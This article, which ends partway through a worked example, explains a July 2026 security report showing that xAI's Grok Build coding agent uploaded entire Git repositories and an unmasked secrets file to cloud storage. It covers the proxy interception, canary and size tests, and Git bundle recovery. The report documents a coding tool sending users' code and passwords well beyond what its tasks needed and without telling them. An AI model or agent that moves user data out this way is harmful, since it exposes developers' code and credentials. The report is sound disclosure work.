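# Cereblab's July 2026 finding that Grok Build uploaded whole Git repositories

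## Grok Build and what a cloud coding agent has to send

Grok Build is a coding agent made by xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. A coding agent is a program that reads and changes software by following instructions in ordinary English. In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, published in July 2026, the pseudonymous researcher cereblab (2026) presented network traffic intercepted from version 0.2.93. The traffic showed Grok Build copying entire code repositories, including past versions, to storage that xAI controls on Google's cloud, regardless of which files the task needed.

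A coding agent whose AI model runs on a company's servers has to send some code to them, as cereblab acknowledges. To judge the finding, readers need to know how much of a project an ordinary task requires and what a repository contains, which is usually much more than its owner sees on opening the folder.

### One turn of a coding agent

A chatbot can write code, but the user has to copy it between the chat window and the editor. Coding agents read and write files directly, run commands and check the results, as Engadget's *How to use SpaceXAI's Grok Build* explains.

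Grok Build splits its work between a client on the developer's machine and a model on xAI's servers. The developer starts the client by typing `grok` in a project folder. The model has no access to the developer's disk. It takes in text and returns text, which can include instructions for the client to search for a word, open a file or replace certain lines. The client carries out these instructions and sends back the results. TanStack's *Grok Build*, a guide for programmers who want to build the agent into their own products, describes the same division, in which the `grok` program runs this loop and executes the commands, edits and searches where it is installed.

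Suppose a developer has an online shop made up of 300 files, and a function in it named `invoice_total` adds the tax twice. The developer types "fix the tax bug in invoice_total". One turn, from that request to the final answer, might go like this:

1. The client puts together a first message for the model: the developer's sentence, any standing instructions the project keeps for agents, perhaps a list of file names.
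2. The model returns an instruction to search for `invoice_total`. The client searches all 300 files on the local disk and sends back the matching lines, say seven lines from four files.
3. The model returns an instruction to open two of the four, the file that defines the function and the file that tests it. The client sends the full text of both.
4. The model returns corrected lines. The client writes them into the file and shows the developer the change.
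5. The model returns an instruction to run the tests. The client runs them and sends the output, and the model replies that the bug is gone.

The client has sent two files in full and about a line from each of two others. It searched the other 296 in step 2 but sent none of their contents. At 8 kilobytes a file, that is about 16 kilobytes of source code from a 2.4-megabyte project. Network traffic would be somewhat higher because many clients resend the conversation so far with each new message, but this adds no new files.

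In *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, Gergely writes that every coding agent sends its context window, the text given to the model, to the server that runs the model. This includes the parts of the code the agent has read. He considers it abnormal to send the rest of the codebase as well.

How much the agent has to send depends on the task. *Grok Build*, xAI's getting-started guide, which now carries the company's latest name, SpaceXSI, suggests "Explain this repo" as a new user's first prompt, and a decent answer could take dozens of files. The agent also chooses which files to read. If the shop's tests fail because they cannot reach a database, the agent may well open the file that holds the database password and so send the password to the model. The guide says that Grok "reads the files it needs", which is a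 fair description of the five steps above, but few people would expect from it that a copy of the whole project would be sent too.

A coding agent that runs on a rented computer in a data centre needs a full copy of the project there, because that is where it edits the files. Grok Build edits files on the developer's own disk, so this reason does not apply to it. Search is a more plausible reason to upload the code. Looking for an exact word is easy to do locally, but finding "the part that deals with refunds" in a large codebase works better with an index built in advance. Gergely gives Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, as a counterexample to the idea that a server needs the code to build that index. He says Cursor indexes the code on the user's machine and turns it into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what each passage is about. It sends those to its server,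 which stores none of the user's code.

A company may want code that isn't needed to repair `invoice_total`, either for debugging or for training its next model. Gergely acknowledges that a project's history could help with training, but cereblab says the intercepted traffic does not prove that xAI trained on anything.

### What a repository holds

Most developers use Git for their projects. Git is a program that records versions of files, and a folder it tracks is called a repository. Each time a developer saves a version, Git stores a commit, which is a snapshot with a date and a note. The chain of commits is the commit history, which Git keeps in a hidden subfolder next to the visible files.

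Deleting a file removes it only from the newest version. Say the shop's developer committed a file containing a password in March, noticed the mistake in April, deleted the file and committed again. In July the folder no longer contains the password, but the March snapshot is still in the history, and anyone with a copy of the history can recover the password with a command or two. So it matters whether an upload contains a project's current files or its Git repository. The copies cereblab intercepted were Git bundles, single files that pack a repository and its history so that someone can unpack them elsewhere.

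Git records only tracked files, which are the ones the developer has added. A project list, normally a file named `.gitignore`, specifies files to skip, such as downloaded libraries, temporary output and logs. The folder on disk can therefore contain files that aren't in the repository, and the repository's history can contain material that is no longer in the folder. Cereblab claims that Grok Build uploaded the repository, meaning every tracked file plus the history. It did not test whether ignored files left the machine and makes no claim about them, so Gergely's headline, which says "all your local files", goes further than the evidence.

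The distinction matters most for `.env` files, small text files that hold the settings a program needs when it starts, very often including database passwords and access keys for outside services. Developers are usually advised to have Git ignore these files, but people forget, and adding a `.env` file to the ignore list after committing it neither stops Git from tracking it nor removes the old copies. A `.env` file can therefore leave a machine when the agent opens it during a task and sends its text to the model, or when Git is tracking it and the repository is uploaded.

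The copies went to a bucket, a named storage container rented from a cloud company. The bucket in cereblab's report is called `grok-code-session-traces`, and xAI rents it from Google. Google runs the machines, while xAI decides who may read the files and how long they stay. Grok Build reached xAI's servers through two relevant addresses. It sent the conversation and the files the agent opened to `/v1/responses`, the model channel. It sent archives and repository copies to `/v1/storage`, the storage channel, for keeping. The model channel can carry everything in the shop example.

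Code sent through either channel may be kept, because AI companies also retain records of what passes through their models. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) compared the case with Anthropic, which began keeping user data from two new models for 30 days for safety work, although several of its business customers had zero data retention agreements, under which a provider agrees to keep none of their data. xAI was therefore not unusual in retaining data. But a provider that keeps the shop's repository holds all of its contents, rather than just the two files that a month of conversations about `invoice_total` would contain.

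### Grok Build by July 2026

Grok Build was about two months old when cereblab tested it. xAI announced an early beta on 14 May 2026 in a post on X, which LatestLY's *Grok Build* (2026) reproduced. At first, only subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, which cost $300 a month, could use it. Channel Dive pointed out that rival products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, had been out for more than a year, and Musk had admitted that xAI was behind in coding, according to Çelebi's *xAI launches Grok Build coding agent for developers* (2026).

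The restriction lasted eleven days, until xAI opened the beta on 25 May to everyone with a SuperGrok or X Premium Plus subscription. The Tech Outlook's *xAI launches an early beta of Grok Build* (2026) includes xAI's post announcing the change. By July some use was also free. One of cereblab's sessions ended with a notice that the account had reached its "free Grok Build usage limit". Cereblab signed in through a browser with a consumer account, as an ordinary customer would, so the findings describe what such a customer got by default.

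xAI pitched the product at professional software engineers. xAI's *Introducing Grok Build* describes a plan mode, in which the developer approves or rewrites the agent's plan before any work starts, after which each change appears as a before-and-after comparison. These features let a developer supervise what the agent does to the files. What the client transmits is a separate matter. The same page describes a "headless" mode, which runs a single prompt from the command line with no interactive session, and cereblab used this mode for some of the tests because it makes a run easy to repeat.

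On Wednesday 8 July xAI released Grok 4.5, which it marketed more for coding and agent work than for chat, as Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026) reported. It became the default model in Grok Build, according to Washington Examiner's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.5 on same day OpenAI rolls out new model*. Gergely writes that it was close to the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models of the time at coding and cost 60 to 70 per cent less. He adds that Grok Build was the easiest way to try it, and that many developers did so. The number of people running the client therefore probably jumped in the few days before cereblab's report came out that weekend.

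One intercepted request specifies `grok-4.5` as the model, so cereblab most likely captured it on or after the model's release on 8 July, unless xAI had already enabled the model for some users.

Cursor also worked with xAI on training Grok 4.5. Accounts differ on whether SpaceX already owned Cursor by then. Axios described the acquisition as complete, while The Information, covering the same launch, called Cursor a "soon-to-be subsidiary". Gergely found it baffling that a company with Cursor's engineers in the same corporate group had not used Cursor's indexing method. This is a little less puzzling if the purchase was still pending, though the two companies were clearly already working together.

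xAI's own position had changed several times in half a year, and the coverage uses a confusing range of names as a result. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026, in a deal that Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, reported. On 6 May Musk announced that xAI would stop being a separate company and that its products would carry the name SpaceXAI, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New ‘SpaceXAI’ Brand* (2026). The official change came on 6 July, two days before Grok 4.5, as Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) recorded. Yet another name followed in the autumn. Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence", as Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported on 4 October.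 The software did not keep up with any of this. The part of the client that handled uploads had the internal name `xai-data-collector`, and "xAI" remains the simplest name for the company throughout.

### Who cereblab is

The report appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub under the handle cereblab, with the byline "Independent AI Safety Checker". It gives no real name, employer or qualifications. The author writes mostly as "I" and describes capturing their own traffic on their own Mac. Two of the projects used as test material are named `cereblab_api` and `cereblab_auth`, which suggests, though this is a guess, that the author builds software of their own and did not set up the handle just for this report.

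Journalists described Cereblab differently. The Stack's *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users* refers to "an independent security researcher", Gergely to an AI safety researcher, and *SpaceXAI’s Grok programming tool was uploading its users’ entire codebase* to "researchers". The plural may come from the report, which switches to "we" in the passages on what it did not prove but gives no other sign of a team.

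A reader therefore can't check whether the author has a stake in one of xAI's competitors or a record of accurate work of this kind. But readers don't have to rely much on the author's reputation, because the report includes the commands for repeating the tests and digital fingerprints of the captured files, which anyone with a copy can use to confirm that it is unaltered. The author also retracts an earlier conclusion that the largest uploads had failed and never left the machine.

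## The first test: a planted secrets file

Cereblab first tested what happens to the passwords in a file once Grok Build has opened it. This required a project containing fake passwords and a way to read the client's encrypted traffic.

### Reading encrypted traffic

Grok Build encrypts its connections with TLS, the standard used for `https` web addresses. Someone who records the traffic from outside can see which server the client contacts and roughly how much it sends, but can't read the contents. TLS also guards against impostors by requiring the server to present a certificate, a digital document that confirms its name and is signed by an authority the computer already trusts. If anyone else signed it, the client drops the connection.

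Cereblab got round this with mitmproxy, a free program that sits between a client and a server and decrypts what passes through. It contains a certificate authority of its own, and the owner of a computer can add that authority to the computer's trusted list. Cereblab did so on the Mac with one command, which needed no administrator rights, and then started Grok Build with a setting that routed its traffic through the proxy. A request then travelled like this:

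1. The client asks the proxy for a connection to `cli-chat-proxy.grok.com`, the xAI server that handles both the model channel and the storage channel.
2. The proxy opens its own encrypted connection to that server and reads the names on the server's real certificate.
3. The proxy makes a substitute certificate with the same names, signs it and presents it to the client.
4. The client finds the signing authority on the computer's trusted list, accepts the certificate and sends its request.
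5. The proxy decrypts the request, saves a copy, encrypts it again and passes it on to xAI.

For every request, a small script recorded the server, the path (such as `/v1/responses`), the request's type and size in bytes, and the response's status code. A status of 200 means the server accepted the request. When a request went to one of xAI's servers, the script also saved its body (the content sent) so that cereblab could search it for particular words.

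Some programs block this method with certificate pinning, which means they accept only certificates their developers chose in advance, even if the computer trusts others. Mitmproxy's *About Certificates* explains that a tester has to alter a pinned program before the proxy can read its traffic. Grok Build did not pin its certificate, so cereblab could test the program as xAI distributed it.

xAI seems to have left this open on purpose. Some companies inspect all encrypted traffic on their own networks, and xAI's *Enterprise Deployments*, a setup guide for such customers, tells them to install their proxy's certificate in the operating system's trusted list. That is more or less what cereblab did. A company with inspection of this kind could in principle have found the same uploads in its own logs.

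The need for a proxy also shows that the connection was encrypted. Some of the coverage is misleading on this point. Gergely, for example, writes several times that Grok Build sent `.env` files "unencrypted". Encryption in transit protected the files from eavesdroppers on the network, but xAI could read everything it received. Cereblab's own word, "unredacted", is more accurate because it means that the client did not mask the passwords before sending them.

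### The secrets in the model channel

Cereblab ran the test under a consumer login on a Mac with an Apple processor. The test material was a throwaway repository in which each file held a canary, a marker that occurs nowhere else. If a marker turns up in a captured request, it shows which file the text came from. The secrets file, which the report calls both `.env` and `secrets.env`, contained two lines:

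`API_KEY=CANARY7F3A9-SECRET-should-not-leave`

`DB_PASSWORD=CANARY7F3A9-DBPASS`

Both lines appeared word for word in a request to the model channel. They made up about 75 of the 48,070 bytes in the request body. Cereblab found them with an ordinary text search, which anyone with the saved file can repeat. All six markers in the repository appeared in the saved model-channel requests, the two fake secrets along with those in the source files and the README.

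The report doesn't give the prompt for this run. Its condensed instructions for repeating the capture use "read every file", and all six markers turned up, which fits a prompt like that. If the run used one, the agent opened the secrets file because its instructions covered it. Cereblab also writes that Grok Build "reads liberally" and will open any file relevant to a task, including a `.env`. That may well be true, but this test can't show it. Someone would have to give the agent a series of ordinary tasks and count how often it opens a secrets file unasked.

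The fake keys are also a weak test of whether Grok Build masks secrets at all. Programs that look for leaked keys often recognize them by their format, such as a long random string starting with `sk-`, and the fake keys look nothing like that. Cereblab acknowledges this and claims only that this particular file was sent unmasked. Still, a filter that checked the file's name, or labels such as `DB_PASSWORD`, should have caught both lines, so if the client had a filter, it evidently checked neither.

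Git was tracking the secrets file, and cereblab did not repeat the test with an ignored one. This probably makes little difference for the model channel, because the agent can read files from disk whether or not Git tracks them.

The saved body also does not prove that xAI's server accepted the request, because it contains only what the client sent and not the server's status code. This is a small gap, since the client had sent the password whether or not the server accepted the request.

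### The copy made for storage

The same secrets appeared in `session_state`, a compressed archive of about 16 kilobytes that the client had prepared for the storage channel. Grok Build queues such archives in a folder on the user's disk before uploading them. Cereblab copied that folder's contents while the agent was still running, unpacked the archive and found every marker inside.

Coding agents commonly keep a record like this of each session. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* warns people who want to publish such logs that they can contain secrets, private code and the output of commands. Claude Code and Codex write theirs to folders on the developer's machine. Grok Build does too, according to Traces' *New Adapter* (2026), an announcement from a service that displays agent sessions. Once an agent has opened a `.env` file, a full record of the session will include the file's text. The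 `session_state` archive was probably a packed version of much the same material. It was unusual for the client to make a copy for xAI.

The archived copy is the more serious of the two. The first copy is used to answer the developer's request, and a provider could discard it afterward. The archive isn't used for the answer, and the client sends it to a storage channel. xAI may have kept the model-channel traffic as well, but how long a password in that traffic survives depends on the company's retention policy, whereas an archive in a storage bucket stays there until someone removes it.

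A stored password works until its owner changes it. Until then, anyone who can read the bucket can get the password, including employees with access and intruders. Deleting the archive doesn't help if somebody has already copied the password, so Axios noted that developers might have to replace their keys and database passwords even though xAI had said it would delete the data.

Cereblab describes this archive as uploaded and accepted with status 200, which is slightly more than the surviving evidence for this run supports. The copy that cereblab unpacked, which contained a password, came from the queue while it was still waiting to be sent. The log showing storage requests returning 200 comes from a different run, with a 12-gigabyte repository, in which every recorded upload was accepted. The emptied queue doesn't show that the archive reached xAI either, because cereblab says the queue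 empties both when an upload succeeds and when the client gives up on one.

Later evidence makes the missing step easy to believe. In *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, Willison (2026) found a function named `upload_session_state()` in the code xAI released on 15 July, though by then it only returned an error. He also quotes xAI as saying that it retained data by default during the early beta for users without a zero data retention arrangement. There is little reason to doubt that Grok Build routinely uploaded archives of this kind, although nobody can produce the reply for this one.

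### The control run

Cereblab tested whether the client sends the model everything in the folder, regardless of which files the agent chooses to read. It added a file named `untouched_secret.txt`, with its own marker, and gave the prompt "Reply exactly OK, do not read any files". The marker did not appear in any captured request.

This rules out the suspicion for the model channel, at least in that run. The secrets appeared in the conversation in the first run because the agent had opened the file, and a file it doesn't open does not enter the conversation another way.

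The result is much weaker evidence about the storage channel. Compression changes the bytes of a file, so a text search of a compressed upload will miss a marker even when the file is inside. Cereblab could not unpack the piece of the codebase upload from this run, so it limits its conclusion to the model channel. The caution was justified, because a later test recovered an unopened file from a storage upload.

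The control also differs from normal use, since developers rarely tell an agent to read nothing. A more informative test would have been to ask the agent to fix one file with a `.env` file next to it, without saying whether to read the `.env` file. That would have shown whether the agent leaves secrets alone when it doesn't need them, which is what most users would want to know.

### "Cloud AI tools send context"

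Cereblab concedes that a cloud agent sends the files it opens, and many developers would already expect those to include any passwords left where the agent can open them. But it says that Grok Build differed in three ways. Grok Build sent a secrets file unmasked, it kept the contents in a storage bucket when it could have processed them without keeping them, and it did so by default through a mechanism that the setup materials did not mention.

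The first of these is the weakest, because this test involved only Grok Build and so gives no reason to think that rival agents mask the secrets in files they open. The Hacker News, a security news site, points out that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini also send the files they open. Masking can also hide faults from an agent. If a program can't log in to its database because of a stray character in the password, an agent that sees only asterisks won't find the error.

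By default, developers had little say in what the agent opened, although the objection depends on their having some. According to xAI, Grok Build automatically approves file reads in all its permission modes, including the one meant for high-security use. Developers can write a rule that blocks the agent from reading certain files, but they have to do it beforehand. Otherwise the agent can open a `.env` file in the middle of a task without asking.

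The objection explains why a file's text has to go to the model, but not why a second copy has to be stored in an archive. The Hacker News likewise describes the problem as a credential file that was sent and stored unmasked. xAI might want the archive for debugging, but then the copy serves the company, and users could reasonably expect to be told about it.

It is harder to establish whether users could have heard about the uploads. Cereblab checked only the install script and the quickstart materials, and says xAI may have described the uploads elsewhere. xAI's guide for companies would be a natural place. The 16 June 2026 version traces a user's data through six phases, from the prompt to the end of the session, and mentions a session history stored on the user's own disk, but not an archive sent to xAI. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) recorded that it was only on 28 July, more than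 two weeks after the report came out, that xAI's security FAQ gained a section on Grok Build's privacy controls and a consent screen for data retention.

The guide also lists the servers that a company's firewall must allow, and describes `cli-chat-proxy.grok.com` as "Inference proxy, settings". The storage channel used the same server, so a company that allowed only the required addresses would not have blocked the archives. Blocking the whole server would have cut Grok Build off from its model too.

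## The 12-gigabyte test: how much was uploaded

The client compressed its storage uploads, so cereblab could not search them for a planted marker, but it could measure their size. The uploads would grow with the project if Grok Build stored all of it, but would stay small even for a large project if it stored only the files a task needed.

### Four repositories

Cereblab built repositories of four sizes, filled them with random data and started a new Grok Build session for each. Compression shrinks data by finding patterns, which random data lacks, so an archive of it should be about as large as the original. The size of an upload is therefore a fair guide to how much of the repository it contains.

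| Repository | Uploads observed | Log |
|---|---|---|
| 64 MB | One request of 50,548,145 bytes to xAI's server | Not kept |
| About 600 MB | Dozens of requests of about 7.5 MB to xAI's server | Not kept |
| About 3 GB | Parts of 50 MB sent directly to Google's storage service | Not kept |
| About 12 GB | 73 requests of about 75 MB to xAI's server before cereblab stopped the run | Kept |

According to cereblab, all of these uploads succeeded, but there are no saved logs for the first three repositories. The Hacker News repeats the claim that larger repositories produced larger uploads, which is probably true but depends mostly on those three unlogged runs. A saved log supports the claim that Grok Build could upload several gigabytes.

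The upload method changed with repository size. The client uploaded the smallest repository in a single request. From 600 MB upward, it split the upload into pieces, as programs usually do with larger uploads so that a dropped connection loses only one piece. At 3 GB, it used xAI's server to set up the upload, then sent the pieces directly to Google. At 12 GB, it sent the pieces to xAI's server again, each ten times as large as those at 600 MB. Cereblab does not explain why the client switched back, and size alone doesn't account for it.

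The upload of the 64 MB repository was also smaller than it should be if the data could not be compressed, at about three-quarters of the repository's size. One possible reason is that cereblab generated the random data as base64, which writes data as text using four characters for every three bytes. Compression removes nearly all of that extra length. Three-quarters of 64 MB, counted in units of 1,024, is about 50.3 million bytes, within half a per cent of the request's size. This is a guess, but if it is right and cereblab made the largest repository the same way, a complete upload of it would have been about 9 GB instead of 12.

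Cereblab found no limit on the total size of an upload in this range, but in a later run xAI's server sent settings that capped each file at 1 GiB.

### From 73 chunks to 5.10 GiB

The log of the 12 GB run contains 82 uploads to the storage channel and one request in which the client checked what the server already had. The server answered all 83 with status 200. Nine of the uploads were small. The other 73 ranged from 75,014,811 to 75,014,871 bytes, a difference of 60 bytes, as expected if a program cuts a long stream of data into equal pieces.

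The 73 chunks totaled 5,476,083,317 bytes, or 5.48 GB. Cereblab usually gives the figure in gibibytes (GiB) of 1,073,741,824 bytes each, which makes it 5.10 GiB. The small uploads and the check added less than 150 kilobytes.

In the same session the client sent 196,705 bytes through the model channel, in five requests. Divided by 1,024, this is 192 KB. The ratio between the channels is therefore:

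5,476,083,317 ÷ 196,705 ≈ 27,839

Cereblab rounds this to 27,800. Axios reports "about 26,000", almost certainly because it read the rounded figures as decimal units. Dividing 5,100,000,000 by 192,000 gives 26,563. This ratio is too low because reading GiB as GB reduces the larger number by 7 per cent, while reading KiB as kB reduces the smaller one by only 2 per cent.

Cereblab stopped the run while the uploads were still going, and the last line of the log is another accepted chunk of about 75 MB. Uploading all 12 GB would have taken about 160 chunks of that size. A complete upload was therefore likely but not demonstrated. Penligent's *Grok Build CLI Repository Uploads, What the Wire Capture Proved*, an article on a software vendor's blog, makes the same distinction.

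Cereblab did not unpack the chunks, so it also inferred from their volume that they contained the random files. The inference is strong because nothing else in the session was nearly that large. It is less certain that the 5.10 GiB contained no duplicate data, because the client prepared a new snapshot of the project for each turn, and parts of two snapshots could have been uploading at the same time. Cereblab found that the queue of snapshots waiting to be uploaded could grow to tens of gigabytes and fill the user's disk.

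### What the ratio measures

The ratio shows that the files did not pass through the model, since no compression can fit 5 GiB of random data into 192 KB. The storage uploads therefore cannot have been a by-product of the agent reading files and passing them on. Cereblab ran this session interactively and did not record the prompt, but the argument holds for any prompt.

Several news reports misread the ratio as comparing the upload with what the coding task needed. Axios wrote that the task "required just 192 kilobytes", and The Hacker News described the difference as a gap between "what the model needed and what left the machine". The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* attributed to Cereblab's analysis a claim it doesn't make, that the upload was 27,800 times larger than the task required. Without the prompt, nobody outside Cereblab can tell whether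 the session included a coding task at all.

Both numbers in the ratio are poor guides to ordinary use. The larger one depends on the size of the repository cereblab built and when it stopped the run. If the client had sent the full 12 GB with no further model traffic, the ratio would have been about 61,000. By contrast, cereblab later recovered all of a small repository from one upload of 152,102 bytes, which is less than the model channel carried in the 12 GB session.

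The smaller number is also a poor measure of how much file content was sent. In the secrets test, the planted secrets made up only a tiny part of the request that contained them. The five requests in the 12 GB session averaged about 39,000 bytes, most of which was probably material the client sends with every request, such as instructions to the model and descriptions of the tools it can use.

To measure how much more Grok Build uploaded than its users' tasks required, someone would have had to run ordinary tasks on ordinary projects and compare the size of the files the agent opened with the size of the upload. For the online shop described earlier, with 16 kilobytes of relevant code in a 2.4-megabyte project, the upload would be about 150 times the size of the relevant code, before counting the Git history or any compression.

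### The refused model requests

The session also hit a usage quota. Cereblab was on a free account, and xAI's server refused one model request with status 402 ("Payment Required") and three with status 429 ("Too Many Requests"). The only other failure in the log was a 404 on a request to update the session's records, which was unrelated to uploading.

Cereblab does not say explicitly whether these four refusals are among the five model requests that make up the 192 KB. They probably are, because it gives five as the channel's total and took the refusals from the same log. If so, the model answered at most once, and the session is an even worse measure of what a task needs, because an agent that gets no answers can't go on to open files. Anyone with the log could check by counting its lines.

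Alternatively, all five counted requests may have succeeded, with the four refused requests left out of the count. If each refused request was as large as the largest counted one, 60,394 bytes, the model channel would have carried about 438,000 bytes. The ratio would then drop to roughly 12,500, which is still far too large for the files to have gone through the model.

The upload continued after xAI began refusing the model requests. The server accepted 76 storage requests at or after the first 429 and at most seven before it, so at least 66 of the 73 large chunks, or about 90 per cent of the data, went out once the refusals had begun. Cereblab concludes that the upload did not depend on the model answering.

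Another of Cereblab's runs suggests that this is too simple. The quota stopped a session on a real project before the client had uploaded any file contents. Perhaps a turn had to start before an upload could, and the upload then continued by itself, but Cereblab did not test this.

### The retracted conclusion

Cereblab retracted the conclusion that the client had tried and failed to send archives of several gigabytes and had then deleted them from the disk. The evidence for that conclusion was a reading of less than 1 MB from nettop, a macOS tool that shows each running program's network traffic.

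The reading was low because nettop was measuring the wrong process. Cereblab had limited the count to one process ID, the number an operating system gives to a running program or part of one, but Grok Build uploaded through a separate coordinator process with its own ID. The program contains the message "spawning background coordinator", which fits this explanation.

Counting all traffic to xAI's server, whichever process sent it, would have caught the 12 GB upload but not the 3 GB one. For the 3 GB upload, the client used presigned addresses, which are web addresses with built-in temporary permission to upload, so it could send the data directly to Google. A company that monitors its developers' machines could easily make either mistake.

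The proxy avoided both problems. A program normally passes its network settings to the processes it starts, so the coordinator's traffic would go through the proxy too. The proxy also logged requests to Google as well as xAI.

Cereblab's account of the retraction is slightly confused. It writes in one passage that the early version wrongly concluded that the uploads had failed, and in another that an earlier draft wrongly took the emptied upload queue as a sign that they had succeeded. There may have been two drafts with opposite mistakes. The published argument for the 12 GB upload is based only on the requests that the proxy logged and the server's replies, not on the meter or the queue.

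### The evidence for the bucket

The saved log shows the 73 chunks arriving at xAI's server, `cli-chat-proxy.grok.com`. It can't show where xAI put them afterward, because that happened outside cereblab's computer. The evidence that they went to a Google bucket comes from elsewhere.

Some of the evidence is in the program itself. Developers distribute programs like Grok Build as machine code, but addresses and messages inside them often remain readable, and the standard `strings` command lists them. Cereblab found the bucket's name, `grok-code-session-traces`, along with `storage.googleapis.com`, the address of Google Cloud Storage (GCS), and the message "Uploading bytes to GCS via proxy". The proxy in this message is presumably xAI's server, which has "proxy" in its name, and not the one cereblab installed. If so, the message agrees with the log of the 12 GB run, which suggests that the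 client sent data to Google through xAI's server.

However, a program can contain addresses it never uses, and this one also included code for Amazon's storage service, which cereblab describes as an alternative path. More specific evidence comes from a metadata file in the upload queue, which Grok Build had prepared for one of cereblab's own projects. It gave files in that project destinations beginning with `gs://grok-code-session-traces/`, where `gs://` is Google's notation for a location in a bucket. Each destination ended in a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, so the service could avoid storing identical files twice. Because the quota cut this session short, the metadata file shows the intended destinations but does not show that the contents arrived.

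The uploads at 3 GB would have been the most direct evidence, because the client sent them to a Google address that included the bucket's name. Cereblab saw these requests, but a later run in the sweep overwrote the log, and the file reserved for them in the evidence list is an empty placeholder. Cereblab put off repeating the capture until the quota reset. It later upgraded to a paid SuperGrok account, which lifted the quota, but the published analysis still lists the capture as missing.

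## The unopened-file test: a whole repository recovered from one upload

After the 12 GB session, Cereblab captured and unpacked an upload small enough to fit in a single request. It was a working copy of the project, including a file that the agent had instructions not to open. Nobody unpacked the 5.10 GiB of uploads from the 12 GB session.

### A file list without the files

The test took two attempts. The researcher used `cereblab_api`, one of cereblab's own projects, and added a file named `src/_probe/never_read_canary.txt`. The file was unrelated to the rest of the project, and cereblab never asked the agent to open it.

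On the first attempt, the free account's usage quota ended the session before the client had uploaded any file contents. Cereblab could still copy the client's upload queue, which included a manifest listing the planted file and 30 of the project's real source files. The metadata file described earlier, with its destinations in the Google bucket, came from the same session.

A program must read a whole file to compute the fingerprint in its destination. If the planted file had a fingerprint, as cereblab's description implies, the client had already read the whole file. But a program can read a file on the user's disk, and even prepare to send it, without the contents leaving the machine.

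### The captured bundle

Cereblab repeated the test on a paid SuperGrok account with the "Improve the model" privacy setting switched off. The planted file contained the marker `CANARY-XR47P2-NEVERREAD-UNIQUE`. The prompt was "Reply with exactly: OK. Do not read or open any files." Replying with one word requires no code, so the task could not explain any code found in the traffic.

The client sent a 152,102-byte request to the storage channel, and xAI's server accepted it with status 200. The request body was a Git bundle. Cereblab ran `git clone` on it and recovered a project folder with 47 files and a history of four commits. The files included the planted one, with its marker intact.

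In its account of the first attempt, cereblab describes the same project as having 298 files, not 47, and doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps 298 was everything in the folder, including downloaded libraries and other files outside Git, and 47 was the number Git tracked. The bundle can't show whether untracked files left the machine by another route.

The recovered marker is better evidence than the byte count from the 12 GB session, which showed that a lot of data had left the machine but not what it was. Penligent points out that a large upload could in principle consist of logs, cached data or the same conversation sent repeatedly. Recovering the marker word for word rules these out. It also rules out the client having sent only file names or fingerprints, since nobody could have recovered the marker from those.

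Cereblab unpacked this bundle from the body of an intercepted request. In the secrets test, it had unpacked an archive from the queue on its own disk, where a file can remain without ever being sent. Git also checks a bundle while unpacking it, and refuses to clone one that is cut short or depends on older commits it doesn't contain. The successful clone therefore shows that the client sent the whole bundle, unlike in the 12 GB run, which cereblab had stopped partway through.

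Anyone with a copy of the bundle can clone it and find the marker. But the file alone can't prove that it was sent over the network, because any developer can make a bundle of their own project with one command. Cereblab's evidence list includes the bundle and its digital fingerprint but no traffic log for this run, so readers have to rely on Cereblab's account of the server's reply. Repeating the test would be the best check, but The Hacker News reports that the same version of the client stopped making storage requests on 13 July, which makes that much harder.

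It is also unclear whether the 12 GB session used the same kind of package. Cereblab treats it as the same mechanism at a larger scale, but the program contains the name `after_codebase.tar.gz`, whose extension normally indicates a compressed archive of a folder, not a Git bundle. The separate destinations for individual files in the first attempt suggest another method. The client may have had several ways to package a project, and the 75 MB chunks could have been pieces of a bundle or of something else.

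### The second project

Cereblab repeated the test on `cereblab_auth`, an unrelated project built to run on Cloudflare's servers. The client uploaded a 31,743-byte bundle, which the server also accepted. Cloning the bundle recovered that project's own marker, `CANARY-AUTH-4T8K2-NEVERREAD`. The first result is therefore unlikely to have come from a peculiarity of `cereblab_api`, such as a damaged repository or an unusual configuration.

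The two repositories that Cereblab calls independent did contain independent code, but the same person tested both with the same version of the client, and apparently on the same Mac and account. The account is the biggest limitation, because settings from xAI's servers controlled the client's uploads. Another customer running the same version could have received different settings and seen no upload. The two tests also don't cover Windows, Linux or companies with a zero data retention agreement.

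Both uploads were also small. Many commercial repositories have thousands of commits and several branches, which are parallel lines of development. Cereblab doesn't list the branches in either bundle, so it isn't clear whether the client packed all of them or only the one in use. If it packed them all, a company's abandoned or unannounced features could have gone to xAI along with its current product.

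### How a deleted key stays in a bundle

Git stores the text of each file separately from the commits. Each commit lists the files in that version, with a pointer to each file's text, and also points to the commit before it. A branch is a name that points to the newest commit. To bundle a branch, Git follows these pointers backward and packs everything it reaches into one file.

Suppose the developer of the online shop has saved two versions:

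| Version | Files listed | Previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `checkout.py`, `keys.txt` | None |
| 2 | `checkout.py` | Version 1 |

In version 1, `keys.txt` contains the line `PAYMENT_KEY=demo-4417`. The developer notices the mistake, deletes the file and saves version 2. Somebody then makes a bundle and passes it on:

1. Git starts at the branch, which points to version 2. It packs that commit and the text of `checkout.py`.
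2. Version 2 points to version 1, so Git packs that commit as well. If `checkout.py` has not changed, Git doesn't need a second copy of its text.
3. Version 1 lists `keys.txt`, so Git packs the text of that file, including the key.
4. The recipient runs `git clone shop.bundle`. The new folder shows only `checkout.py`, because Git opens the newest version.
5. The recipient runs `git show HEAD~1:keys.txt`, which asks for the file as it was one version earlier. Git prints the key.

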